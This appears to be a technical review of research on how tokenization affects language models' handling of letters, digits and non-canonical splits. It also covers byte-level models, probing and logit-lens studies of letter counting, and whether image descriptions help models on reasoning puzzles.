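Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*, splitting the text into canonical, random or character-level tokens. The random splits could cut canonical tokens into smaller ones but never joined any. The models had not been trained on such splits. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept on average.

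| Model | Random splits | Character-level splits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models could not have done this if they handled their tokens only as arbitrary numbers. A model that treats the tokens 2, 6, 1 much like the single token 9 must have learned something about how the sequence and the single token are related.

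The averages somewhat overstate how much ability the models keep, though, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model that understands nothing still gets some answers right. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, Llama fell from 68.2 to 44.2 percent with character-level splits. It kept 65 percent of its original score, but guessing alone would get 25 percent of the questions right. Llama kept only 19.2 of the 43.2 points it had scored above chance, or 44 percent.

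### Does one model show the crossover?

Zheng and colleagues also built tasks where they expected smaller pieces to help. In one, the model counts how often the most common letter occurs in a word of five to ten letters that is normally a single token. In another, it lists five words whose first letters spell a given acronym, and in a third, it chooses which of four descriptions fits a piece of code. They report these results for Llama, which they also tested on the 20 benchmarks, so we can check whether smaller pieces help the same model on some tasks and hurt it on others.

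| Task for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Canonical | Character-level | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing code | 68.6% | 82.9% | +14.3 |
| Acronyms | 49.7% | 57.4% | +7.7 |
| Counting a letter | 66.5% | 73.5% | +7.0 |
| CUTE (manipulating letters and words) | 68.0% | 52.7% | −15.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 76.2% | 53.8% | −22.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.2% | 44.2% | −24.0 |

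With the same weights and text, character-level splits improve letter counting but harm performance on MMLU. The counting result is unlikely to be due to chance, because a difference of 7 points on 1,001 words is more than three standard errors, even if we ignore that the same words appeared in both conditions.

However, the crossover depends on which letter task we choose. CUTE tests whether models can spell words and rearrange their letters, and Llama and the other two models all did much worse on it with character-level splits. Llama's scores on CUTE and MMLU both fell, so comparing those two would show no crossover. Since Zheng and colleagues were looking for tasks that would improve, their gains show that smaller pieces can help with letters but not that they usually do.

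The CUTE score may have fallen because the instructions were also split into single letters. An evaluator could check this by splitting only the word whose letters matter and keeping the canonical tokenization for the rest of the question. If the score then rose above its canonical level, that would mean splitting the word helps the model and splitting the instructions had lowered the score.

The improvement on code is the largest of the three but the hardest to explain by access to letters. Recognizing that a program checks whether a matrix is symmetric doesn't require counting its letters. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the improvement either, because Llama got worse on all 11 multiple-choice benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model gets better access to the spelling of the code. It may also benefit from the extra computation that comes with a longer input.

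Splitting words into separate letters removed only about a fifth of Llama's counting errors, lowering its error rate from 33.5 percent with canonical tokens to 26.5 percent. Letters hidden inside tokens cannot explain the remaining errors. The model may count badly, or the unusual input may have confused it.

### Correct words that look misspelled

A non-canonical split is more detailed, but it is also unfamiliar to the model. In the small vocabulary, the tokenizer always joins h and ug, so a model trained on its output would never encounter them as separate, adjacent tokens. In a real model's training data, unusual runs of short tokens appear mostly in rare words, names and misspellings.

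Zheng and colleagues tested whether Llama confuses non-canonical splits with misspellings. They gave it a correctly spelled word with a non-canonical split and a misspelled word with its canonical split, and asked which was misspelled. The chat model was right 55.8 percent of the time and its base version, which was not trained as an assistant, 48.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Yet both versions could recognize the oddly split words. When asked to repeat a word and correct any typos, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

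This weakens one half of the crossover. Llama's lower score on MMLU doesn't necessarily mean that it lost some special access to whole words, because people would also do worse on an exam that seemed full of typos. The other half still holds, since the model counted letters better even though the input appeared to contain typos.

It is also easy to mistake a base model's strange style for an inability to read the question. When the base models had to continue a text in single letters, they produced fragments such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Yet the base version of Llama recognized the words about as well as the chat version did. Zheng and colleagues think that base models imitate the misspellings they perceive, while chat models have learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like.

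After training on instructions and answers, a small base model gave fluent replies to questions split into unusual pieces, with 79 percent of its words on a list of common English words. Without the markers that separate the user's turn from the answer, that share fell to 7 percent. The model apparently needs a clear sign that it should answer the text instead of continuing it. An evaluator who tests a base model with unusual splits should therefore score something other than free text.

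### Beyond English

English may be an easy case, since tokenizers and training data both favour it. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three chat models on six tasks in 27 languages. They sampled at random from all valid ways to split the text, instead of only cutting canonical tokens further. The table gives the average drop in score as a share of the canonical score.

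| Model | Random splits | Character-level splits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice as large as in the English tests, although the tasks and the method of choosing splits also differ. The models lost more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi see this as a sign that robustness depends on how the tokenizer treats a language. But this is a correlation, and languages with many tokens per word often also have less training text.

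The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Tamil and Bengali, because Qwen's canonical tokens in these languages are already close to single characters and there was little left to split. For the same reason, long tokens that hide individual letters are unlikely to explain Qwen's errors with letters in Tamil.

Ghosh and Jyothi trained models further on differently split texts, and training on English alone made them more robust in other languages. English texts contain almost no information about the spelling of, say, Hindi tokens, so the models must already have had more information about those tokens than they could use. Similarly, GPT-4o got better at counting m's after training only on counting r's. Part of the loss from non-canonical splits is therefore a failure to use information the models already have, which training can reduce.

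### The same word in different tokens

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) looked at unusual tokens in what models write, rather than in the input. They put brackets around 5 percent of the words in news articles, skipping very common words, and told open models from four families to replace the bracketed words and leave everything else alone. They ran more than 11,000 trials and sorted the results by whether the model wrote a new word, repeated the old word with the same tokens, or repeated it with different tokens.

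Ayoobi and colleagues call the last result a phantom edit. For example, a model could write "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable" instead of as a single token. A reader sees the same word, but its token IDs are different. They argue that the model treats the new IDs as a new word, and therefore treats the instruction as followed.

The trials show that phantom edits happen in all four families, including in larger models, but not how the models represented these edits internally. Ayoobi and colleagues found that 72.2 percent of Gemma3-4B's phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token. They attribute this mainly to words that have two entries in the vocabulary, one with a leading space and one without, such as " February" and "February".

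The brackets alone might produce such a change. In "in [February]", the word follows a bracket, so its token has no leading space. In "in February", it normally has one. A model that copies the word and drops the brackets will therefore write a different token without changing the word. The experiment needs a control in which the model only has to copy the article without its brackets. If just as many tokens change there, these phantom edits result from ordinary copying.

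In about 20 percent of Gemma's phantom edits, the word was split into more tokens in the output than in the input. The proposed explanation is more likely to apply to these cases, but even they could be accidents, since token sampling was partly random.

Ayoobi and colleagues then blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. Phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5 percent of trials, and the models made more real replacements. This is good evidence of a use failure, meaning that the models could find suitable words but had failed to do so. It is weaker evidence that the tokenizer caused the failure, because blocking a word's tokens makes the word harder to repeat, whatever caused the repetition. It would also help a model that had ignored the instruction.

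### Grouping digits

Numbers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can regroup digits without making the pieces smaller. In 2024 Singh and Strouse showed that digit grouping affected how accurately leading models did arithmetic and what kinds of errors they made. Zheng and colleagues followed this up using Llama-3.1, whose tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. The tokenizer splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, whereas a person would group the digits from the right, as 1,000,000.

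When the groups start from the left, a group's place value depends on the length of the number. The first group of 1000000 is 100, which stands for 100 ten-thousands, but in a six-digit number the same token would stand for 100 thousands. When the groups start from the right, the last group always counts ones, the group before it counts thousands, and so on.

One of their problems is 8492079913 + 4877278482:

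| Grouping | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | 849, 207, 991, 3 | 487, 727, 848, 2 |
| From the right | 8, 492, 079, 913 | 4, 877, 278, 482 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, 913 + 482 = 1,395, so the sum ends in 395 and 1 carries over to the thousands. The thousands are then 079 + 278 + 1 = 358, and the full answer is 13,369,358,395. We don't know whether Llama adds this way, but regrouping the digits raised its accuracy on 1,000 such additions and subtractions from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

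This is the study's best evidence for an interface limit. Each ten-digit number takes four tokens under either grouping, so extra computation from a longer input cannot explain the improvement. The regrouped numbers should have been harder because they were less familiar, though the model may have had some practice with numbers written with commas. The weights are also the same, so Llama must already have had what it needed to solve the additional third of the problems.

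More than half of the errors disappeared, but almost 30 percent of the answers were still wrong, so left-to-right grouping was not the only obstacle. *AI-rithmetic* similarly reports that models that read one digit at a time still misaligned long numbers.

### Models that learn from bytes

A byte-level model reads text as bytes, roughly one per English letter. Unlike a chat model given non-canonical splits, it was trained on bytes throughout, so separate letters are normal input for it. But it has different weights from the token-based model it is compared with, so researchers have to make sure the two don't differ in other important ways.

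Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained pairs of models at five sizes. Within each pair, both models saw about the same amount of text. The difference on CUTE was enormous:

| Parameters | Token-based model | Byte-level model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 69.9% | 99.2% |
| 400 million | 70.8% | 99.2% |
| 700 million | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| 3 billion | 80.8% | 99.9% |

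Making the token-based model 15 times larger removed just over a third of its errors, while switching the smallest model to bytes removed 97 percent. A model with only 200 million parameters is unlikely to reach 99 percent on such a test without training on similar tasks, so the result probably shows how well each kind of model can learn to manipulate letters, not what it can do without that training.

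The training also differed in ways unrelated to letters. Unlike the token-based models, the byte-level models had extra features for short runs of bytes, and for the first 30 percent of training they read bytes in averaged groups of four. Wang and colleagues found that the two methods together help both kinds of model predict text, but help byte-level models more.

In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) matched their models more closely but trained only one pair. Both models have about 350 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The token-based model has a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The byte-level model processes groups of four bytes in most of its layers and single bytes in a small final part.

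| Test | Token-based model | Byte-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Letter tasks, five worked examples | 17.8% | 20.8% |
| Letter tasks, after further training | 40.0% | 53.7% |
| Factual questions | 16.5% | 7.0% |

The letter tasks include counting, reversing words and finding the letter at a given position. With only a few worked examples, the two models did about equally badly, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The byte-level model did better only after both had trained on 200 examples of each task, so access to the letters helped it little until it had learned to use them.

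Even then, the byte-level model got 46 percent of the answers wrong. It had no tokenizer to cause those errors, although processing bytes in groups of four may have made individual letters somewhat harder to distinguish. Wang and colleagues' near-perfect scores suggest that more suitable training can remove most such errors. When a byte-level model fails on questions about letters, evaluators should therefore suspect a lack of suitable training before a missing concept.

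The ranking of the two models reverses on the factual questions, and both differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Maliyawala and Lisal suspect that a model can store names more efficiently as whole tokens, but they did not test this. They also trained each model only once and started the two with differently scaled random values, which may account for part of the gap.

### Converting a model to bytes

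A third approach converts an existing model instead of training two from scratch. *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, published in *Nature*, presents one such method. According to LMU Munich's October news item, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the conversion takes less than one percent of the training such a model usually needs and largely preserves the original's performance. Valentin Hofmann, the study's last author, says the converted models are "substantively better" at tasks such as spelling a word backwards, but the news item gives no scores.

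One advantage of experiments that convert a model from tokens to bytes is that the original and converted models start with much of the same knowledge. But conversion involves further training, which could itself improve spelling, especially if the training text includes spelling exercises. A fair comparison would give the original model the same further training but keep its tokens, so that any remaining difference would be due to the bytes.

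### Longer inputs and more computation

A model that reads a text in four times as many tokens does about four times as much computation on it, which may help with tasks unrelated to spelling.

Wang and colleagues found that byte-level models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token-based models that had used the same total computation in training. When they ran the layers of a token-based model four times, it closed most of the gap in prediction and answered questions better than the byte-level model. Much of the general advantage of byte-level models may therefore come from the extra computation they use.

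Computation is less likely to explain the results on CUTE. The largest token-based model has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest byte-level model. Even if it reads only one token for every four bytes, it does roughly four times as much computation on the same text, yet it scored 80.8 percent and the byte-level model scored 99.2. The number of steps might matter more than the total computation, but we would expect a gap this large if access to letters were the main difference.

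Smaller pieces also have disadvantages in training. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) imitated the effects of tokens one at a time in a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two of these effects clearly improved the model's predictions. The first was reading more text for the same amount of computation. A model that read bytes in groups of four for its first 50,000 training steps overtook an ordinary byte-level model soon after it switched to single bytes.

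The second effect came from information about where a tokenizer would split the text. A tokenizer uses later text to determine where a token ends, so the end of a token provides information about what follows. For example, a space can come only after a token ends, so a model given the boundaries can rule out a space until then. Marking the ends of tokens helped more than marking their beginnings, which provide no information about later bytes. A byte-level model lacks this boundary information, so its lower score on a general test may have nothing to do with letters. Maliyawala and Lisal's models read the same text, so the first effect can't explain the difference in their factual scores, but the second might.

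Longer inputs can also exceed the length a model was trained on. Maliyawala and Lisal trained their token-based model on sequences of 512 tokens, which hold only about 900 bytes of computer code. On the same stretches of code within that length, the token-based model scored 0.600 bits per byte and the byte-level model 0.656, where lower is better. With windows of 2,048 bytes, the token-based model scored 0.843 and the byte-level model 0.669. Someone who tested only the longer windows would have concluded that bytes are better for code.

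Splitting text into characters carries the same risk when the question is long. It also doesn't show whether Llama got better at describing code because the pieces were smaller or because the longer input gave it more computation. To test this, an evaluator could put meaningless tokens before the canonical version until both inputs had the same length. If Llama improved just as much with the padding, the extra computation would explain the improvement.

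## Does a model hold information about letters that it fails to use?

Chat models keep much of their ability when their input is split into single letters, so they must have learned a lot about how their tokens are spelled. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may therefore have the information it needs to count them correctly. Researchers have found plenty of spelling information inside models, but showing that the models use it is harder.

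### Learning to spell without seeing letters

A model meets the same word in many different splits. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, give the example of "dictionary" in a GPT tokenizer, where a space before the word changes the result:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "dictionary" after a space | dictionary |
| "dictionary" without a space | d, ictionary |
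| "dictionaries" after a space | diction, aries |
| "dictionaries" without a space | d, iction, aries |
| "dicionary", a misspelling | d, icion, ary |

These forms appear in similar contexts, so a model predicts text better if it treats them alike. Learning the letters lets it connect all of them, including misspellings it has never seen, without learning each connection separately. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like this one occurs in over 200 different splits in a large sample of training text. Computer code adds more splits, because programmers abbreviate words and run them together. Alphabetical lists and words that people spell out, such as "t h e", provide more direct evidence of spelling.

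Splitting a few words at random during training improved spelling information in Kaushal and Mahowald's experiment, but splitting many did not. They trained simple word representations on text with some words split at random, then used a probe to test which letters each token contained. The probe's score rose from 63.2 to 66.0 when they split 5 percent of the words, but fell to 62.3 when they split half, probably because each token then appeared less often. *StochasTok* reports that random splits during training also help language models learn spelling.

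Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, looked for other sources of letter information by altering the training text of a small model. They used a probe to predict whether a token contained a given letter, a task where guessing would score 50 percent. The probe scored 66.7 percent after the model was trained on ordinary text, and 58.2 percent when they had replaced every letter at random, which left no real words. The remaining clues came from the tokenizer's merge rules. A token can end at a certain letter only if the tokenizer did not first join that letter to the next one, so neighbouring tokens reveal a little about each other's letters.

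Spelling rules also help the probe. When Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces, the probe scored 80.3 percent on pieces from later in a word but 50.1 percent on pieces that began one. A later piece has to continue an English word, which limits the letters it can contain. Meaning and grammar provide weaker clues. For example, many words that begin with "sl" relate to sliding, and 85 percent of adverbs contain a y, compared with about 12 percent of all words.

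### Why letter skills appear late in training

Writers seldom mention the letters in a word, because readers can see them. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, compare spelling to common-sense facts that are too obvious to write down. They describe the problem as low mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another:

*I*(*X*; *C*) = E[log (*p*(*x*, *c*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*c*)))],

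where *x* is the text around a word, *c* is the word's spelling, and E stands for the average. The result is zero if the text and the spelling are unrelated.

This formula doesn't quite capture their idea. If each word has one spelling, the surrounding text gives as much information about the spelling as about the word, and language models predict words from surrounding text rather well. But little text connects a token with its letters.

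To study how models learn this connection, Cosma and colleagues removed the clues that real language offers. They invented vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 words, each a random string of four, six or eight letters with its own token. They trained models with about 10 million parameters on 19 tasks using random sentences. Seven tasks involved whole words, such as reversing their order. The other twelve involved letters, such as deleting every r or capitalizing every third letter, but none required counting. A word that lost a letter no longer had its own token, so it appeared in the answer as single letters. The models had to work out the spelling of each token from many such fragments.

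On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. With 8,192 four-letter words, the smallest model had not started to succeed after 750,000 training steps, while a model with 150 million parameters started after 81,000. With a small added component that gave it the letters in each token, the smallest model started to succeed after 77,000 steps.

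Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with percolation theory. Links added at random between isolated points form only small clusters at first, but beyond a certain number of links, most points quickly become connected. Here the points are tokens and letters, and the links are the connections the model has learned. The theory predicts that the delay grows in proportion to √(*VK*), where *V* is the number of words and *K* the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the delay by √2, or about 1.41. The larger models come close. When the vocabulary doubled to 16,384 words, the delay grew by a factor of 1.44 in one model (from 180,000 to 260,000 steps) and 1.36 in another (from 81,000 to 110,000).

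The scoring makes the rise look more sudden than the learning was, because one wrong character made a whole answer wrong, as with GPT-5's ciphers. For a sentence of sixteen four-letter words, improving accuracy per character from 95 to 99 percent would raise the share of perfect answers from about 2 to 45 percent. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that strict scoring affects the curves, but they cite earlier work in which less strict measures changed direction at the same point.

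### Probes for spelling

To build a probe for letter counts, researchers collect words with known counts, such as the number of r's in each word. They run the model on each word and save its internal activity at one layer as a list of numbers, **h**. They then train a classifier, the probe, to predict the count from **h** without changing the model. The simplest probe multiplies **h** by a table of learned weights, **z** = *W***h**, to get a score for each possible count, and chooses the count with the highest score. If the probe does much better than guessing on new words, **h** contains information about the count.

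The first probes for spelling examined only embeddings, the learned values that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to write out a token's letters one by one. It spelled 32.9 percent of the tokens it hadn't been trained on from GPT-2's embeddings, and none when random numbers replaced the embeddings. Learning to spell "dog" makes "dogs" easier, so Itzhak and Levy also tried removing related and similar tokens from the training examples, and the figure fell to 16.5 percent.

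Kaushal and Mahowald asked only whether a token contained a given letter. They reported a score of 93.7 out of 100 for GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Sato and Sasano argue that this figure applies only to the letter z. Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown supports this, with scores above 93 for rare letters such as q and z but only 83 to 86 for a, e, o and u. Sato and Sasano also point out that long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can succeed partly by detecting length. When they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 88 to 84 percent.

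More recent models can spell much better than we would expect from their embeddings. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models a few examples and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama-3-8B spelled 94.4 percent of them perfectly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 58.9 percent. In the three models other than Amber, a probe could usually read the first letter from the embedding, but it did worse with each later letter. The later letters became readable in higher layers, starting a little before the halfway point in Llama-3-8B. The probe read the activity just before the model wrote each letter, so we would expect the letter to be readable in the last layers of any model that spells well. The rise in probe accuracy around the middle layers is more informative, because it came at about the layer where three of the four models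 attended most to the token they were spelling.

### The logit lens

A probe is trained separately from the model, so it may find information in a form the rest of the model cannot use. The logit lens avoids this by reusing the model's last step. After the final layer, a model multiplies **h** by a fixed table to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens rescales the activity in an earlier layer and applies the same step to it. The result is roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

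Suppose the lens shows "2" as the top answer at a middle layer when a model counts the p's in "apple", but the model's final answer is "1". The layers in between must have changed the answer, and researchers can check each one to see where. The lens can miss a count that an early layer encodes in a different form from the last layer, though a probe might still find it.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

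Datta and colleagues used both methods on letter counting. They tested 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models had to complete 10,000 sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a single token. The correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3.

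All the models did little better than chance. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma defaulted to "1" for nearly every word, while Llama chose each number about equally often. That default may explain why Qwen and Gemma did worse on vowels and on words with more tokens, since vowels and letters in long words are more likely to occur two or three times.

The probes did much better than the models. Datta and colleagues report these results for Qwen2.5-3B:

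| Position of the activity | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the word | Count in that token | Above 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% |

Datta and colleagues found that the count was readable whether or not the model answered correctly. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so some information is apparently lost before it reaches that token.

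They then applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers each from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. At each step, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. This gap widened mainly in the last two layers. The table shows how many percentage points each component added. (A feed-forward block, unlike an attention head, processes each position in the text separately.)

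| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, second-to-last layer | 4 | almost none |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward block, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the correct count in favour of a fallback answer. They found similar patterns in the larger models. Instruction tuning mostly changed the fallback, so the models alternated between "1" and "2", and accuracy stayed around 40 percent. They infer that neither size nor further training solves the problem. This may be true of models with up to 9 billion parameters, but GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82 percent of the words in Xu and Ma's test.

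### Is the count really there, and does the model suppress it?

The probe results probably overstate how well the models encode counts. Datta and colleagues kept words from appearing in both training and testing, which prevents the probe from memorizing answers. But "dictionary" could still be in one set and "dictionaries" in the other, and related words accounted for about half of Itzhak and Levy's success. A probe could also use word length as a clue. In addition, the averages include easier letters such as q. Few words have more than one q, so a probe for q mostly has to detect whether there is one at all, and guessing would be right half the time.

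Even so, these shortcuts are unlikely to explain accuracy above 90 percent for individual tokens. Hiraoka and Inui's models also spelled most tokens correctly without a probe. The tokenizer therefore doesn't keep models of this size from learning which letters a token contains.

The evidence for suppression is weaker because Datta and colleagues measured the gap between the wrong answer and the correct one, which can grow without the correct answer becoming less likely. If a layer raises the probability of "1" from 30 to 60 percent and leaves the correct answer, "2", at 20 percent, the gap grows from 10 to 40 points and counts as suppression. They also examined only cases where the model answered wrongly, so the gap had to be positive by the final layer. The last layers are a natural place for it to open because the model settles on its output there.

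In Qwen, the correct answer may even have become more likely. They report that the last layer raised the probability of the fallback answer by about 30 percent, but that its components widened the gap between the two answers by only 9 + 8 = 17 points. If the first figure is also in percentage points and covers the same questions, the probability of the correct answer must have risen by about 13 points. The last layer would then have promoted both answers, but the wrong one more strongly.

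Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity with its activity on a similar prompt, as in the tests of circuits. For example, they took activity from "The number of a's in apple is" and inserted it while the model processed "The number of a's in ada is". They scored the effect much like faithfulness, using the model's preference for the correct answer for "apple". A value of 1 means the replacement fully restores this preference, and a negative value means it weakens the preference further.

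No single attention head carried the count. One head in a late layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a value of about −0.10 to −0.15, which fits the suppression account. But Datta and colleagues used only prompts for which the model already preferred the correct answer. For a model that nearly always answers "1", these are mostly prompts where "1" is right, so their patching results provide little evidence about the failures they wanted to explain. A better test would switch off the suspected components on questions the model gets wrong. If those components suppress the correct count, accuracy should rise more than when researchers switch off other components of similar size.

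### Would this be a use failure?

If a model contains the correct count and answers "1" anyway, tokenization did not prevent it from getting the necessary information, which rules out one kind of interface limit. Another kind remains possible: the model may be unable to give its answer in the required form. Datta and colleagues accepted only one form of answer, so to rule this out they would have to show that the model also fails when it can answer in another way.

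A use failure also requires the model to have the concept of counting, and a probe for letter counts cannot establish that it does. "Apple" may be a single token, and a model could store the fact that it has two p's the way it stores the fact that apples are fruit, without being able to count anything. Showing that the model can count would require a control task, such as counting words in a list. A use failure is therefore a plausible explanation for these 12 models, but it is not yet established.

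### Readable information and used information

The main objection to drawing conclusions from probes is that the model may not use the information a probe finds. For example, to predict the words around "quickly", a model has to represent that it is an adverb. A probe can use this to predict that "quickly" probably contains a y, even if the model has never connected the word with that letter.

Itzhak and Levy's second experiment also shows that spelling information a probe can recover from a model's embeddings may not help the model. They trained the embeddings to encode spelling before training the model on text, and a probe could then spell 93.5 percent of unfamiliar tokens. But after 1,000 training steps, the model predicted missing words no better than one that had started with random embeddings. Either the first model made little use of the spelling information, or the second quickly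 learned as much about spelling as the task required.

Some researchers nevertheless treat a probe as a measure of competence. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. Probes scored 97 percent on syntax, while the models scored 56.1 percent when asked which of two sentences was better. Probes can succeed without meaningful information, so the researchers also trained a probe on random numbers and lowered the real probe's score if the random one beat chance. For example, if the real probe scored 90 percent and the random one 60 percent, the corrected score would be 0.9 × (1 + (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.5) = 0.72.

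This correction removes one source of error but doesn't show that the model uses the information. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe trains on many labelled sentences and the model gets only a question. Instruction tuning brought the models' answers on grammar closer to the probe's without changing the probe's results much. We would expect this if the models had learned to use information they already had. The tuned models in the counting study showed no such improvement.

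*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) proposes measuring a model's competence by changing the information it holds and observing the effect on its answer. An earlier method, amnesic probing, removes everything that a simple probe can use to detect a property. When researchers did this in the early layers of BERT, later layers could often recover the property, probably because BERT also encoded it in a form that such probes cannot detect. A model whose answer stays the same after the removal may therefore still use the property.

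Davies and colleagues instead change the activity slightly until the probe reads a different value, and then let the remaining layers run. They define competence as

*C* = E[*S*(*M*(*x* | do(*z*)), *G*(*x* | do(*z*)))],

where do(*z*) means setting a property to the value *z*, *M* is the model's answer after the change, *G* is the answer that would then be correct, and *S* is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If researchers change the activity for "seventeen" so that the probe reads three e's instead of four, a competent model should answer "three". If they change whether the probe reads the word as a noun, the answer should stay the same. The difficulty is to change one property without disturbing others.

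If a model holds a letter count but fails to use it, changing its internal count should have little effect when the model gives its fallback answer, but should change the answer in a setting where the same model succeeds, perhaps after a few worked examples. If the change has no effect in either setting, the readable count is probably a by-product.

Hiraoka and Inui have causal evidence of this general kind for spelling. In Llama-3-8B, they switched off the 100 neurons that most influenced each letter position. Accuracy fell only a little for the neurons linked to the first two letters, but substantially for those linked to later ones. So some of the activity they identified contributes to spelling, but they would need to compare these results with switching off 100 randomly chosen neurons to show that the damage was specific. Even then, a model could use the letters for spelling but not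 for counting.

### Testing a model for lost or inaccessible knowledge

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they try to tell whether a patient has lost knowledge or just can't access it. Some of their criteria also work for models, and the most useful is whether a cue helps, such as an instruction to spell the word before counting its letters. This instruction adds no information about the letters, unlike typing them out for the model, so a model that then succeeds must already have known the spelling.

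Consistency is hard to interpret, though it is easy to measure. A model with randomness switched off always gives the same answer to the same question, so the evaluator has to change the wording. Datta and colleagues used five wordings for base models and could check whether each model got the same words right with all five. But a model that always answers "1" would be perfectly consistent, even if it had every letter count stored. Rapp and Caramazza raised the same objection about patients whose access to intact knowledge is permanently blocked.

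Word frequency can serve as a third test when researchers know what text the model trained on, because missing knowledge should affect rare words most. Kaushal and Mahowald found that the letters of rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier to read from GPT-J's embeddings than those of common ones. This gives no sign that spelling is missing mainly for rare words, but it measures how well the probe worked, not how well the model answers. To test the model's answers, an evaluator would have to compare common and rare words of the same length in the counting task.

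The remaining criterion, whether longer pauses between questions help, has no real counterpart in a model, because its weights don't change between questions.

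## How much do vision, answer format and working space hide?

Many evaluations use pictures, require a particular answer format or take hundreds of steps. Like tokenization, any of these can make a model fail even if it has the concept. Researchers have tried removing each obstacle to see how many of the failures disappear.

### Describing a picture before reasoning about it

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find these puzzles easy, but models that accept images have often done badly, and many researchers took this as a sign of poor reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspected in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) that the models were misreading the grids. They point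 out that people also find the puzzles much harder when they see rows of numbers instead of colours.

In their experiment, a model first describes each image in words without seeing the others, so it can't work the rule into its descriptions. Then a model receives all the descriptions along with the original images and tries to solve the puzzle. The researchers compared this with the usual method, in which the model gets only the images.

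The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler rules than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of drawings shares a property that another group lacks, and the model has to say which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, certain objects make a board light up. Given a new set of objects, the model has to say that the board will light up, that it will stay dark, or that there is too little evidence to tell.

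| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

Mini-ARC gives the most convincing of these results because the answer is a whole grid, which a model is very unlikely to guess. On Bongard-LOGO, guessing would get 50 percent right. The error counts correspond to 100 questions, so the improvement from 62 to 73 could be due to chance. ACRE has three possible answers. If a success means one correct prediction, LLaVA-1.5 did worse than random guessing when given only the images, and about as well as guessing when given its own descriptions.

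The effect on ACRE was much larger when GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning. The score rose from 34.5 to 82.5 percent, not far below the 93 percent GPT-4o scored alone from the images. LLaVA's weights hadn't changed, so it must already have been able to do most of the reasoning in these problems when given the scenes in words.

### Do descriptions also make the reasoning easier?

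Wang and colleagues argue that when one model does both stages, any improvement must come from better perception, because a description of a single image can't reveal the rule. They add that the reasoning may even get slightly harder, since the model has more information to go through.

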